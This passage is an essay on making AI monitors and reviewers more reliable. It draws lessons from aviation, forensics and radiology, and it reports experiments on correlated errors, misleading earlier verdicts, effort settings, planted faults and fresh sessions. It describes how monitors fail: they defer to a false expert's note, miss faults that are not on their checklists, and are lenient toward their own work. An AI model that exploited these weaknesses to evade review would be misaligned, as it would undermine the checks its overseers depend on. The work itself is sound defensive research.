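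Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open-weight models to test whether mixing model families reduces shared errors. They trained probes on the models' internal numbers to judge whether claims were true, then counted how often two probes both accepted a false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so developers would learn more by measuring what two reviewers both miss than by checking which company made them.

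That measurement normally requires cases with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial check that works without known answers. It involves asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses shared errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Depending on the method and dataset, it caught between 5 and 78 percent of the shared errors.

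Giving the second reviewer different evidence may help more than using a different model. The Delta crew at San Francisco checked what they saw against the navigation system, which did not rely on the runway or taxiway lights. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9 percent of risky proposals. With independent sources, the figure was 22.9 percent. For an AI monitor, independent evidence could mean server logs or a fresh test run instead of the agent's own report. To judge the trade-off, a developer would also need to know how many safe proposals each method rejects.

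### A second reviewer with a wider question

Radiologists rarely missed the breast mass on a lung scan when they had a checklist of possible findings. Shin tried a broader remedy for AI reports that covered only a lung nodule. GPT-4o mini wrote reports on 24 scan descriptions and left out the dangerous finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and asked it to flag any omitted critical finding, and it caught all 24.

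A reviewer that flagged every report would have scored just as well, so Shin also tested 24 scans with no dangerous finding. Sonnet raised three false alerts, none of them about a supposed emergency. In one, it disputed the classification and follow-up of a nodule, and in the other two it flagged reassuring details missing from the report.

Because there were only 24 scenarios, the true recovery rate could be as low as about 86 percent. The false alerts would also matter more in routine use. If one report in 100 omitted something dangerous and the reviewer wrongly flagged 12.5 percent of the others, only about 7 percent of its alerts would be correct.

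The experiment also doesn't show that a second model was necessary. GPT-4o mini reported nearly all the dangerous findings when asked for everything significant, so the wider question may explain most of the result. A separate reviewer is still useful when the first model has to keep its report short.

### Judging before seeing the context

Forensic laboratories use sequential unmasking to stop context from shaping an examiner's reading of the evidence. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and records its features. The examiner sees the suspect's print only after that, and any later change to the record stays visible. After the Mayfield case, the FBI began requiring examiners to document the crime scene print before the comparison. The main evidence for the method is experiments showing that context changes examiners' conclusions. There is less evidence on how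 many mistakes the procedure prevents.

AI developers can go further, because a model can judge the same case twice with no memory of the first attempt. One copy could review an agent's work without seeing any earlier verdicts, while another gets the full context, including those verdicts. If they disagreed, a person or program could check whether the extra context had led the second copy to new evidence or had only changed its conclusion. Separate sessions matter because Gemma 3 12B became overconfident in its first answer when it could see that answer.

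This two-copy procedure is an inference from other results. Brown and colleagues tested four simpler countermeasures against the false expert's note, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools. One was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable or adversarial and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. Another was a checklist that required the judge to work out the task's requirements and cite evidence for each before passing the work. The third was a short guide drawn from the judge's past runs, with advice such as verifying claims and taking requirements literally. The last was an audit, in which a second pass without tools overturned any "fail" verdict that did not cite a specific failure.

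| Countermeasure | Correct verdicts that the note made wrong | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Guide from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Audit of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The warning prevented the most harmful flips, but it also prevented more than half of the corrections. Some corrections come from better checking, so a judge that ignores every note loses some of that checking.

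Whether the warning helps depends on how reliable the notes are. Suppose a judge is right on 75 of 100 pieces of work, and a note contradicts every verdict, as in the experiment. At the rates in the table, the judge would end up with 69 correct verdicts with no countermeasure, 74 with the warning and 68 with the checklist.

Now suppose the notes come from an independent reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time. They would contradict the judge in 30 of the 100 cases and be right in most of those. If the judge changed its verdicts at the same rates as before, it would get about 80 right without the warning and 77 with it, compared with 75 if the notes were hidden.

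The 5 percent is also a best case. The researchers knew that the threat was a false earlier verdict, and the warning specifically told the judge to distrust it. The same warning might do less against a misleading code comment or a reassuring test report. Brown and colleagues say a countermeasure written without knowing the threat would probably do worse.

Developers also need to choose what to hide from an AI monitor. Forensic examiners distinguish information they need for the comparison from information they don't, such as a suspect's confession. An AI monitor needs to see the user's task and the company's rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI code reviewer without a separate specification can only check the code against itself.

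Song's results are less clear on this point. Hiding the original request hardly changed GPT-5.4's score and raised the scores of two Gemini models by 2 to 3 points. Song did not test whether those gains could be due to chance, and the smaller model's gain depended on how Song scored failed sessions. But a monitor must know an agent's task to judge whether the agent exceeded it.

### Checklists and more thorough checking

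Pilots use checklists so that they don't have to rely on memory for routine steps. The Air Canada crew missed one such step when they failed to tune in the guidance signal. Surgeons use checklists too. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues found no clear improvement after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists. The results may differ partly because some staff used the checklists more carefully than others.

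A checklist helps only with what is on it. The Kegworth crew went through theirs assuming that the left engine was sound, and the Claude judges in the cloud security experiment missed omissions that their fixed list did not cover. Brown and colleagues' checklist probably did little for a different reason. Sonnet had usually found the right evidence already but then deferred to the expert.

Developers can also pay for a more thorough review. Many current models have an effort setting that affects how much they reason and how many tools they use. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 code changes written by AI agents. Fifty-five of the changes were faulty but had passed an ordinary set of tests, and 35 were sound. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests.

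| Reviewer | Faulty changes accepted, low effort | Faulty changes accepted, high effort | Sound changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, although the improvement for Sonnet was less certain than for the other two. For Opus, nearly all the improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, it accepted 18 changes without any reasoning, and six of those were faulty.

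Even at high effort, each model accepted at least 45 percent of the faulty changes. The models may have performed better than this suggests, because for 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. When Shen and colleagues left these 32 out, the evidence that high effort beat low effort was no longer conclusive.

Opus's memory may also have misled it. The code came from a public project, and in many reviews Opus relied on its memory of the official fix. It accepted 71 percent of the faulty changes in those reviews and 46 percent in the others. A model that remembers the right solution might be too lenient with a change that looks similar, but the difference could also be because those cases were harder.

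These results suggest that extra effort helps when a reviewer would otherwise skip a check. It is less promising against a false note, because the Claude judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment changed correct verdicts more often in longer runs.

### Planted targets and bursts of practice

Airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the weapon was not real. This gives screeners feedback, makes weapons seem less rare and lets managers measure how many threats screeners catch.

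A few planted targets may not change what screeners expect. In the mammogram experiment, the inserted cases raised the base rate of cancer only slightly, and the radiologists still missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. To raise the base rate from 0.3 to 10 percent, a clinic would have to add about 108 cancer cases to every 1,000 ordinary mammograms. Reading those extra cases would be a lot of work for radiologists, but planting targets is much easier when software can add them to images that screeners have to view anyway.

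Wolfe and colleagues tried a range of remedies for the prevalence effect in a simulated baggage search, and most failed. A burst of practice with frequent targets and feedback on each answer seemed to work. People did better in a later block with rare targets and no feedback. Wolfe reports some evidence that this also helps airport screeners, but his group had not been able to try it with radiologists.

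An AI monitor that starts a new session for each transcript has no recent run of clean cases for a practice burst to counteract. If it requires too much evidence to raise an alert, its developers can lower the cut-off directly. A practice burst could help a monitor that reviews many transcripts in one session, but this is an inference from the human results. Practice bursts may be more useful for the people who check a monitor's alerts, most of which may be false.

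Planted faults are still useful for measuring an AI monitor. If developers add 100 faulty transcripts and the monitor catches 80, they can estimate its catch rate for such faults to within about 8 percentage points. They can repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. They can also plant alerts to see whether the people on call would stop a run. The events of 27 June suggest that this is worth testing.

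The result of a test with planted faults applies only to similar faults. If developers plant only violations that are on the monitor's list, they won't discover what the list leaves out. If they plant code from another model, they can also miss the monitor's leniency towards its own work.

### A new session for self-review

Airlines have two pilots partly so that one can notice the other's mistakes, but at Kegworth both had taken part in the decision. People can't choose to forget a decision they made, but a developer can have a model check its work in a new session, where it has no record of writing it. Khullar and colleagues recommend this after finding that monitors were better at telling working code from failing code in a new session.

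Asking a follow-up question in the original session is simpler than starting a new one and can take less computation, because the system can reuse what it has already processed. Developers who choose this option should at least test the monitor on work it has just produced. More reasoning is not a reliable substitute for a new session.

Asking for another review in the same session may produce worse results. Song's reviewers scored 27.1 percent on their first pass in the original session and 21.7 percent on their second, when they found fewer of the planted errors and raised more false alarms.

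### Matching the safeguard to the cause

| Cause of the error | Safeguard | Evidence for AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow instructions | An open question about anything else that is wrong | Tested, in small experiments |
| An earlier verdict | A first judgment made without seeing it | Inference; a warning to distrust the verdict worked in one test but lost useful corrections |
| The model's own earlier work | A new session | Tested, with a clear benefit in one study and little in another |
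| Blind spots shared by two reviewers | A capable second model or independent evidence | Partly tested; the benefit of a different model is hard to separate from that of a better one |
| Skipped checks | More effort | Tested, with many faults still missed |
| A long run of clean cases | Practice with frequent faults and feedback | Inference from human searches |

A developer often won't know why a monitor missed a fault. One way to find out is to rerun the missed cases several times, making one change at a time: asking an open question, removing the earlier verdict, starting a new session or allowing more effort. As in any test for an expectation error, the developer should also rerun some cases unchanged and make the same changes to cases without faults.
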